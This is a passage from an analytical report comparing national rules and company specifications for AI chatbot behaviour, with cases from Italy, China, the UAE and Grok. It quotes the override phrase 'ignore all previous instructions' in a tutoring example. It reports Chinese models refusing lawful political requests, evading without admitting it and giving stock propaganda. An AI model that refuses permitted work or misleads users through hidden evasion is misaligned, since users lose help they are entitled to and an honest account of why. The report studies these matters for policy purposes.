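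Uneven samples can also create differences that have little to do with country. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a survey about ethical principles for AI, 67% of the Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans, so a gap between the two groups could come from age as easily as from nationality. Van Liemt and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, yet all their Nigerian participants were under 35. Zhang and colleagues' samples are better, which makes the similarity they found between countries more credible, at least for everyday requests.

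Translation can push the results in either direction, because a word such as "privacy" may have a narrower meaning in one language than another. People in some cultures also choose the ends of a scale more readily. Alemán and Woods warned that the World Values Survey's measures of values are not reliably comparable outside rich democracies, which casts doubt on some of the evidence that models fit poorer countries badly. The European survey that Wightman and colleagues used is more reliable, and they found that a tendency to choose extreme answers did not explain their main results. But they questioned the models only in English. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so the gap for Indian users may depend on the language they type in.

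Treating each country as one culture probably understates how much culture matters. A devout Muslim in France may want the same things from a chatbot as one in Indonesia, but the usual calculation counts her differences from her secular neighbours as disagreement within France. In Wightman and colleagues' study, the average gap between Protestants and Muslims was more than half as large as the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. This is a reason for developers to let users adjust a model themselves, since a setting for France would suit only some people there.

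What people say they want may also differ from what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with models. Twelve answers contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user preferred the answer with the most errors. The users may not have noticed the errors, which is a reason to doubt that choices between answers show what people want on subjects they cannot check. The comparisons by OpenAI and by Zhang and colleagues both rely on such choices.

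## What do AI companies' behaviour specifications fix worldwide, and what may vary?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. Both fix some behaviour for everyone and leave the rest open to change or judgement, but OpenAI relies more on written rules than Anthropic does.

### Five levels of authority

OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can change it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The October 2025 edition has five levels.

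| Level | Who can change the rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Give no instructions for making weapons and no private information about people |
| System | Only OpenAI | Obey applicable law, and avoid erotica and gore outside contexts such as art, news and science |
| Developer | OpenAI and its business customers, whom it calls developers | Offer legal, medical and financial information without definitive advice |
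| User | Users too, if they ask explicitly | Be honest, and present facts objectively |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Discuss controversial topics, and avoid swearing |

Suppose a school builds a maths tutor on an OpenAI model and tells it to give hints instead of solutions. A pupil who types "ignore all previous instructions" should still get only hints, because the school's instruction outranks the pupil's. But if a library tells the model to reproduce any book in full, the model should refuse, because the rule on respecting creators' rights is at root level.

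Root and system rules had the same authority until September 2025, when OpenAI separated them. OpenAI can now vary a system rule by product or by type of user, but it cannot switch off a root rule without editing the Spec. In December 2025 it added protections for users aged 13 to 17. Governments have not agreed on the age at which children can consent to the use of their data, but OpenAI could choose one age range because it did not need anyone's agreement.

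OpenAI also lists promises that it calls red-line principles, three of which apply to every use of its models. First, the models should never help with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. Second, humans should stay in control of AI, and OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for mass manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. Third, the company is committed to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI.

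OpenAI's other promises cover only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. They concern access to safety information, openness about important rules, and limits on how far OpenAI may adapt the product. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow these principles but does not require it. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the model complies even though the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but the promise of an objective answer applies mainly to ChatGPT, so it may not cover a user in Tokyo who gets the same model through another company's app.

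### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised text on 29 October 2026. The new edition rests on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the chain of command in updated form and dropped much of its detailed style advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The older edition is therefore still a reasonable guide to how the levels work, though individual rules may have changed.

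OpenAI now tells its models to follow relevant social norms by default. This rule is the same everywhere, but a model that follows it should advise a wedding guest in Osaka differently from one in Los Angeles, without any special instruction for Japan. That depends on the model having learned local norms, and models tend to understate how much everyday norms differ between societies.

### Claude's constitution

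Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. In *Claude's new constitution*, it says it wants its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. It also sets a few hard constraints. For example, Claude should never give significant help to someone planning a biological weapons attack. Anthropic supplements the constitution with more specific guidelines, which should never conflict with it.

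The two companies write for different readers. OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, while *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for Claude. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" because it expects the model to reason with human concepts.

A behaviour specification can use rules or standards, a distinction familiar to lawyers. "Do not give out personal phone numbers" is a rule. "Weigh the person's interest against the public's" is a standard, and the German and Japanese courts applied something like it in cases about old convictions. A standard can cope with situations nobody foresaw, including those in cultures its writers hardly know, but outsiders find it harder to check whether a model has followed it. A model that gives a neighbour's phone number to a user in Munich has clearly broken the rule, but one that weighs two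 similar cases differently in Munich and Tokyo may have judged both well or made a mistake in one.

OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would still need written rules, because intelligence does not settle which values should take priority when they conflict. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make all the decisions. This is a good argument for publishing rules on contested subjects. It is weaker for cases the rule writers did not consider, and OpenAI accepts that rules will never cover everything that matters.

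The companies differ only in degree. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear rules. But he credits it with concrete tools, such as worked examples, ranked priorities and a distinction between strong and weak duties.

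### How OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains the company's approach to adapting its AI for different countries, which it calls localization. Few countries can build a leading AI model themselves, and OpenAI reports that governments want "sovereign AI" they can build with the company, not just a translated chatbot. Its OpenAI for Countries programme therefore adapts one global model to local languages, accents, laws and cultural norms.

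OpenAI's universal red lines apply to every adapted version of its models, including those made with governments. In ChatGPT, adaptation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI derives this limit from the levels of authority in its Model Spec. Adaptation may override only guidelines, and objectivity ranks above them as a user-level rule.

OpenAI makes one large exception for legal compliance, which can override rules that adaptation otherwise could not change, but not the red lines. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave out something the Spec would have allowed, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information it left out and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it adds because of the law.

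| What a government might want from ChatGPT | What OpenAI's rules allow |
|---|---|
| Formal address, a local accent and local examples | Yes |
| A kinder account of the ruling party, with no law behind it | No |
| Silence on a subject that the law forbids | Possibly, with a notice in each affected answer |
| Help with persecuting its critics | No, even if a law demands it |

The line between tone and substance is less clear than OpenAI's wording implies. Two countries that claim the same island often have different names for it, so using one name can mean taking a side. OpenAI tells its models to avoid subjective terms on controversial subjects, but that is little help if each name belongs to one of the parties. Making answers locally relevant causes a similar problem. When someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and different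 cultural views without taking a stance. A user in Munich would reasonably expect to read about German law first, and a user in Los Angeles about Californian law. The two answers would then contain different facts, even though the model had followed the same rule.

OpenAI's levels also leave a gap, because the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline. Read literally, this lets OpenAI make ChatGPT more reluctant to discuss controversial subjects in one country. But other rules forbid the model to mislead users by leaving out important information, or to steer them by refusing to engage with controversial topics. In the Spec's example under the guideline, the model should answer a question about Tiananmen Square by describing the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it. The gap therefore looks more like loose drafting than an option OpenAI meant to keep open.

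The pilot that OpenAI described in February gives students in Estonia a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the national curriculum and local approaches to teaching. OpenAI said it was exploring pilots with other countries but did not name them. In that account, it did not report any results or explain whether it had retrained the model or only given it new standing instructions.

Adapting to a curriculum is probably easy in mathematics but harder in history. Estonian lessons presumably spend more time on the Soviet occupation than Brazilian ones do, so a tutor that follows each country's curriculum will select different facts without stating anything false. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions. OpenAI only encourages the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its consumer promises. If Edu counts as such a subscription,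 as it appears to, the promise not to change the balance of facts does not strictly bind the first national version that OpenAI described.

### The neighbour's old conviction

Users in Munich, Los Angeles and Tokyo each ask whether a named neighbour has ever committed a crime. Each neighbour did, decades ago, and old news reports are still online.

Under OpenAI's rules, the model's response depends on whether the conviction counts as private or sensitive information. If it does, the model must withhold it in all three cities, because OpenAI put the privacy rule at root level. Users cannot change the rule, even with a good reason, and neither can businesses or governments.

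The text can support either sharing or withholding the neighbour's old conviction. The case for withholding it is that the neighbour is not a public figure, context matters, and OpenAI explicitly rejects the argument that information is fair to share because someone can find it online. But the examples under the rule are mostly about contact and financial details, not court records, and under the Spec, the model should never refuse a request unless its rules require it. The case for withholding seems slightly stronger, since an old conviction can harm a private person at least as much as a leaked phone number. Careful readers could still disagree, and different versions of the same model could give different answers.

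If the conviction is not private in OpenAI's sense, whether the model should answer depends on local law. No law obviously stops it from answering in Los Angeles. The German ruling gives OpenAI a reason for caution in Munich, but it concerned a magazine's archive and required courts to weigh interests, not automatic removal. The Japanese ruling favours answering in Tokyo, though less clearly for a decades-old conviction than for a recent arrest.

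| Reading of the specification | Munich | Los Angeles | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if the conviction is private | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| OpenAI, if it is not private | Perhaps withhold, with a notice | Answer | Probably answer |
| Anthropic | Judge the case | Judge the case | Judge the case |

The notice in Munich could reveal the very information it is meant to withhold. If ChatGPT says it has left out information about a neighbour's criminal record because of German privacy law, the user learns that the neighbour has one. OpenAI could avoid this only by giving the same notice about everybody, including people without a record. The disclosure rule works much better for a forbidden political topic, because the user already knows that the topic exists.

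OpenAI's privacy rule also has an exception that applies in all three cities. If the user pastes the old newspaper report into the chat and asks for a summary, the model should provide one, because the user already has the information. The exception does not apply if the user only provides a link. A user who finds the report without the model can therefore still get help with it.

Anthropic leaves more to the model. Revealing an old conviction is far less serious than helping someone make a biological weapon, so Claude would probably have to weigh the values at stake, much as a German or Japanese judge would, though it would hear only from the person asking and not from both sides. It might reasonably treat a parent choosing a babysitter differently from someone who is merely curious. Anthropic expects a high standard of honesty, which suggests that if Claude declines, it should do so openly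 and not pretend there is nothing to find.

OpenAI can withhold the conviction everywhere with little legal risk, because Californian law protects a broadcaster's freedom to air the name but does not require a chatbot to repeat it. Applying the stricter rule to everyone would annoy some users, but the company would lose little else and would not need to work out where each user lives. A user in Los Angeles would then be subject to a rule stricter than Californian law.

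### How the layers compare with privacy law

The layers of a behaviour specification look a little like the parts of the privacy system, but each comparison has limits.

| In a behaviour specification | Closest match in privacy law | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Shared principles, such as the OECD's | One company wrote them, and most forbid extreme acts |
| Defaults | National rules | The same default applies in every country until someone changes it |
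| Notices about omitted content | Duties to tell people how an organisation uses their data | The notice goes to the user, not to the person the information is about |

Red lines resemble the OECD's privacy principles most closely when they are vague. Almost anyone could endorse OpenAI's commitment to safeguard people's privacy, but it does not settle what the model should tell the three users. The red line on weapons of mass destruction is fairly specific, yet few people would openly oppose it. Most red lines concern acts that nearly every government already treats as crimes, whereas privacy principles govern ordinary business, where opinions vary. The wide acceptance of red lines is therefore poor evidence that people would also accept a detailed worldwide rule on everyday matters. OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance may prove more contentious because it lacks the national security exceptions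 that the OECD let governments make.

Defaults differ from national rules because users can override them. A ChatGPT user can ask for a one-sided argument and usually get it, whereas a shop in Munich cannot opt out of the GDPR. Defaults are therefore better suited to a country whose residents disagree with each other, because each person can choose, provided they know the default exists. OpenAI's system-level rules are closer to national law, since the company can vary them and users cannot. They also resemble Japan's extra rules for European data, which left the main law unchanged and added duties for one group.

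The transparency duties benefit different people. Privacy law lets the neighbour find out what information an organisation holds about them and object to it. From OpenAI's notice, the user learns that something is missing, but the neighbour never learns that anyone asked. The notice protects access to information, a worthwhile aim that often conflicts with privacy.

Enforcement also differs, because a specification is mostly a promise. OpenAI has published test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, and reports broad improvement in newer models. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, so they may not yet follow some of its rules. Anthropic promises to disclose where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions, but both companies decide what to report about their own specifications.

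### Who may write such a text?

The most basic objection is that a private company decides. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic did not specify who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve changes. He wants accountability, but he does not want the constitution to be hard to amend, because he considers it an early draft on extremely difficult questions. Shany notes that the document gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users and businesses, but praises the company for publicly admitting something so uncomfortable.

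OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also collects public feedback and incorporated some of it in its September 2025 revision. The company argues that written rules restrain it too, because it has to make any change explicit.

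This restraint is real but fairly weak. Critics can compare editions, as Mowshowitz did, and embarrass the company if it drops a promise. But the people who approve the Spec all work for OpenAI, and they revised it five times between September 2025 and October 2026. A legislature can also change its laws quickly, but voters can remove its members. OpenAI acknowledges that it has its own interests. One of the three goals in the October 2025 edition is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, though it also forbids the models to pursue revenue for OpenAI.

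OpenAI also replies that its rules leave most decisions to users. It argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair defence of having few root rules, but it does not cover the defaults, which apply to everyone who never thinks to change them.

Another objection is that the specifications reflect the values of the company's home country. The survey evidence gives this some support, since Meta's default answers suited Americans much better than Indians. Many of the examples in OpenAI's text are also American, including a suicide hotline, university entrance tests and a flat-share in Brooklyn, although others involve Toronto, London and Afghan councils of elders. Some of the text's assumptions would be harder to replace than its examples. Under the October 2025 edition, the model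 should assume that users have, among other things, a weak preference for "self-actualization", a word that people who put family duty or religious obedience first might not choose. The same edition calls for respectful treatment of "less mainstream" cultural and religious traditions, but a tradition that is unusual in San Francisco may be mainstream where the user lives.

OpenAI can answer that users may override these assumptions, that it consulted people in 19 countries, and that country adaptation is meant to make its models less foreign. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also announced in 2025 that anyone could use and adapt the Model Spec without permission. A government could therefore borrow from it, as lawmakers in many countries borrowed from the GDPR. But while a state can enforce its own version of the GDPR at home, its own version of the Spec would not change how ChatGPT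 behaves unless OpenAI agreed or the law compelled it.

Critics of both specifications also want harder examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in OpenAI's latest edition have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them how to handle a difficult case. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made the same criticism of the 2025 text. A worked example about an old conviction would have settled the neighbour's case and shown people in Germany and California exactly what they were disagreeing with.

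OpenAI's promise of objectivity may be the hardest to keep across borders. OpenAI acknowledges that the principle is controversial, because a model that follows it will stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong. Its models should present several views on euthanasia, but the company makes exceptions for genocide and slavery, which models should clearly say are wrong. Most people would agree with those examples, but someone still has to decide whether models should be neutral on blasphemy or gay marriage.

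Objectivity also requires deciding how much space to give each view. OpenAI wants attention to be proportionate to a position's acceptance and the evidence for it. Suppose two countries claim the same island and the evidence is inconclusive. One has 90 million people and the other 10 million. In each, 90% of people support their own country's claim and the rest support the other's, so 81 + 1 = 82 million of the 100 million people support the larger country's claim. A model that counted people would give that claim 82% of the attention, while one that counted countries would give it half. If ChatGPT cannot change the balance of facts from one country to another, OpenAI has to choose a single method for everybody, whether one of these or another.

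Users can soften the result by asking for the strongest case for either side, which the Spec generally allows. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose. But either country could pass a law requiring chatbots to support its claim, and OpenAI would then have to comply with a notice, refuse or leave the market.

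## Where have governments made AI systems behave differently by country?

An AI company can respond to a government's demand by changing its system everywhere, changing it only in that country, withdrawing from the country, or refusing. Companies have done all four since 2023. The best-documented demands from democracies concern personal data and sexual images, while China has detailed rules on how AI systems answer political questions.

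### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban on ChatGPT at the end of the month. OpenAI had no office in the EU then, according to the trade news site PPC Land, so no other country's authority had the right under the GDPR to take the lead on the case.

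OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, told users there why, and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had given people across Europe a way to object to their data being used in training, and it asked Italian users to confirm their age. These changes affected the service more than the model's answers.

The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the judges ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI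 had broken the GDPR. OpenAI had opened its Dublin office in the meantime. noyb's Norwegian complaint about the false murder story raises a similar question about which authority may act. The emergency ban led OpenAI to make changes within weeks, while the fine took 20 months and was then annulled.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, for pictures of real people in bikinis or lingerie. The victims included public figures and private individuals. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and on 15 January 2026 the Philippines became the third country to do so, according to AFP's *Pressure piles on Musk's X to curb sexualised deepfakes* (2026). California opened an investigation, and Britain and France continued to put pressure on X.

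X first limited image editing to paying users. On 14 January it announced two further rules, which DW quotes. Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. X would also "geoblock" the creation of new images of that kind "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Some reports, including *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), described both rules as local, but the wording of X's statement suggests that the editing limit applied everywhere.

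If a man in Los Angeles uploads a photograph of a colleague in Munich and asks Grok to undress her, Grok should refuse under X's rules, wherever he is. If he asks for an entirely new picture of her in a bikini, Grok's answer depends on the law where he is, so German law does not protect her. Google's search results had the same problem, because blocking by location depends on where the user is rather than where the person who needs protection is.

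X announced the change, but it is less clear how well the change worked. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) mentions reports that the feature remained available in other applications.

### DeepSeek's app

South Korea's privacy regulator acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law, and its app became unavailable in Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. The suspension covered only new downloads, and BusinessWorld reported that the website stayed open and existing users could keep using the app.

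The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. The app returned after about two months with a new privacy policy that let Koreans refuse transfers to companies in China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Australia banned DeepSeek only from government devices (Fortune, 2025).

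All these measures concerned where data went and who could see it, and none required DeepSeek to change its answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI is working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials confirmed the company was adapting a model for the UAE government's own use. Unnamed people familiar with the project told Albergotti that it would take account of the country's political outlook and speech restrictions, and one of them said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

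The first part is well sourced, but the political part should count as a report of what the UAE wants. OpenAI was still working out the details in February 2026. Agreeing to the political part would test the limits in OpenAI's rules. They forbid adapting ChatGPT in ways that change the balance of facts, but they may not apply to a product made for a government. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to agree, since an investment company backed by G42 bought shares in OpenAI in 2025.

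The public in the UAE will still get the global version. OpenAI plans to restrict content that Emirati law prohibits and, as it has promised, to tell users when it does.

### China's rules on political content

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so its rules on chatbots mainly bind Chinese companies. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official values that include prosperity, harmony and patriotism. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

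In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Companies completed 238 such filings in 2024, according to official figures cited in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). The Administration also audits models, and in a 2025 campaign it had companies improve their blocking of politically sensitive material.

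The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, according to the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). So a Chinese company may give foreign users a chatbot with different political rules.

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical requirements for these duties. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when they handle filings. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the main text. The refusal test below comes from a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, and the keyword figure comes from *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues.

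| What officials check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | The company drops a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| The model's answers | At least 90% of a sample contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% of 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 |
| All other questions | The model must answer them |
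| Sensitive keywords | The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 |

According to the Tech Jack summary, the second test uses 1,000 questions. A model could therefore still pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The duty to answer everything else is meant to stop companies from refusing all political questions as a precaution.

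Colville and colleagues examined sample test questions that the standards committee appears to have written. One question, in the separatism category, is how to promote democratisation in Taiwan through social media. Another is whether foreign media report on China inaccurately. The only question about biological weapons concerns accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them, and no question tests whether a model would help someone commit suicide. A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence paid for the study, which may have affected its emphasis, but readers can check the questions themselves. The questions suggest that a Chinese regulator and an American company can both require a "safe" model and mean largely different things by it.

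The standard's 90% test applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company that trained an uncensored model and put a filter in front of it would apparently fail. The company has to train the political rules into the model instead. This matters a great deal outside China because training is the hardest method to confine to one country.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

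Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media.

| Model, asked in Chinese | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 0% to 3% |

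About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The models also gave little indication of why they refused questions. ChatGLM would apologise and say that as an AI assistant it could only provide objective information, which fell far short of the notice OpenAI promised.

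Chinese models refused more than foreign ones even when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the gap between the two groups was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between the groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. These results suggest that training data doesn't fully explain the refusals, although decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, and models could have picked up these omissions without anyone intending it. Regulation may also explain why ChatGLM, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect, was the most open of the four Chinese models. But ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, three of the four models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

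Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models on politics at home and abroad separately. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the cities and the word for the government between requests. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it pointed the user to official channels instead.

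| Developers' country | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign country | Refused, about a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| United States (four models) | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused requests about organising most often, including 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without involving any organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make models refuse too much because the penalty for refusing too little is worse. The standard also requires models to answer everything else, but this has evidently not solved the problem.

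Chinese regulation cannot explain the American models' 23%. These models may have been cautious because organising in China is dangerous for the user, but the experiment cannot show whether this was the reason.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the models' answers were evasive without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates how often the models deny help to Chinese speakers.

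The language of a question also affects the opinions a model expresses. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The US competes with China over AI, which gives CAISI a reason to make Chinese models look bad, but the low English figure does little to serve that interest. Russian models show a similar split. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about politicians at very high rates in Russian.

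A company that varies its model's answers by language only roughly adapts them to each region's rules. A Russian speaker in Munich may receive answers meant for users in Russia, and a student in Shanghai who writes in English may receive answers that the Chinese authorities don't want her to see.

### What remains in the downloadable weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's service. This avoids any filters on the service, but not any behaviour trained into the weights.

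Some of the censorship clearly happens in the company's service rather than in the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own interface rejected 20 of them as "high risk", but the model answered the same questions when they were sent through another company's service. Mentions of Chinese leaders were the main trigger for refusals by Chinese models in that study. Three DeepSeek models would not discuss the accounts of a liquor company whose annual report quoted Xi Jinping. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the newer Kimi K3 could respond.

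DeepSeek built more of the censorship into the model itself. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that its R1 model censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. The downloaded version of R1 also censored political subjects. In 97% of these cases it gave a stock answer praising China's position, and in the rest it refused. The collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, so it shows which subjects the model censors but not how often it censors political questions in general.

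If a firm in Munich downloads R1 and runs it on its own server, no customer data goes to China. That removes the worry behind the Korean and Italian orders, but the model still has its political training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once a model's weights are published, no developer or regulator can recall every copy or make users install an update. Many copies exist. According to Colville and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the adapted models that developers put on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in the first half of 2025.

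The Munich firm can retrain its copy, but researchers disagree about how much retraining achieves. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese weights, and found official Chinese narratives in all of them. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that models modified to remove refusals kept their slant on Taiwan.

The American company CTGT got a more encouraging result when it trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over. For example, DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said the evidence showed that China had held Uyghurs in them. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and could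 not explain the result. CTGT also sells customised models, so it gains if customers worry less about inherited censorship.

These findings may be compatible. A firm that adapts Chinese weights starts with everything in them, whereas CTGT copied only a sample of the model's answers and designed its own model for financial work. I expect political behaviour to carry over more often with the first method, but nobody has compared the two properly.

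Retraining can also add another government's rules. Colville and colleagues cite adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the UAE that restrict content on human rights or promote a narrower idea of those rights. Retraining can also remove protections that nearly everyone wants. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warned that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist clever prompts. Developers therefore can't ensure that the red lines in a behaviour specification hold in copies they don't control.

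### Do safety rules spread while speech rules stay local?

In privacy, companies found some security and record-keeping duties easy to adopt everywhere, while rules tied to state power were much harder to reconcile. AI rules might follow the same pattern, with safety rules spreading across countries and political rules applying only in the countries that made them.

| Case | Legal basis | Outcome | Were users told? |
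|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GDPR | Withdrawal for four weeks, then changes in Italy and Europe | Yes |
| Grok, editing photographs | Various national laws and threats | Worldwide change | By public statement |
| Grok, creating new images | Laws against such images | Local change | By public statement |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Privacy law | Local change after a suspension | Yes, in the privacy policy |
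| DeepSeek in Italy | GDPR | Refusal, then an order to block | Unclear |
| ChatGPT for the UAE | Emirati law and a government contract | Local change, planned | Promised for the public version |
| Chinese chatbots | Interim Measures | Local duty with effects abroad | Often not |

The record supports this only in part. X's ban on undressing people in photographs spread, and OpenAI plans to keep Emirati speech rules in the UAE. But X applied a closely related safety rule only where the law required it, and the privacy changes in Korea and Italy stayed mostly local or European. China's rules on political speech fit least well. They are as closely tied to state power as any in the table and legally apply only within China, yet they have reached users in many countries through model weights.

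How a company carries out a rule explains more of these outcomes than the rule's subject does. Moonshot's filter affects people who use Moonshot's service, while DeepSeek's training affects anyone who downloads R1. The cost of regional versions would lead one to expect this, but it doesn't explain everything. X could probably have limited both of its image rules by location but chose to apply one worldwide, presumably because the outrage was worldwide too. Seven cases, most of them prominent enough to make the news, are also too few to support a general conclusion.

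China's influence here differs from the Brussels effect, which depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A developer in Munich who picks a Chinese model wants a capable one at a low price, and may not know that political rules come with it. Licences often let the developer build a product without naming the underlying model, so customers may not know either.

The same openness weakens China's control at home. The Cyberspace Administration can refuse to approve a chatbot and can block a foreign website, but it has much less control over someone in Shanghai who already has a retrained model and runs it offline on a laptop.

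## Could one country accept another's approval of an AI system?

A country that wants to know whether an AI system is safe can test it or rely on another country that has already done so. Privacy law has tools for relying on other countries. Some researchers and companies want similar tools for AI, but few exist yet.

Governments also differ in whether they approve AI systems at all. Many Chinese providers must pass a security assessment before launch. The EU will require checks on high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. The United States has no such procedure. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. CAISI, the American testing centre, also has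 agreements with five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another country could ask for American test results, but it would have no general American approval to accept.

### What a country could recognise

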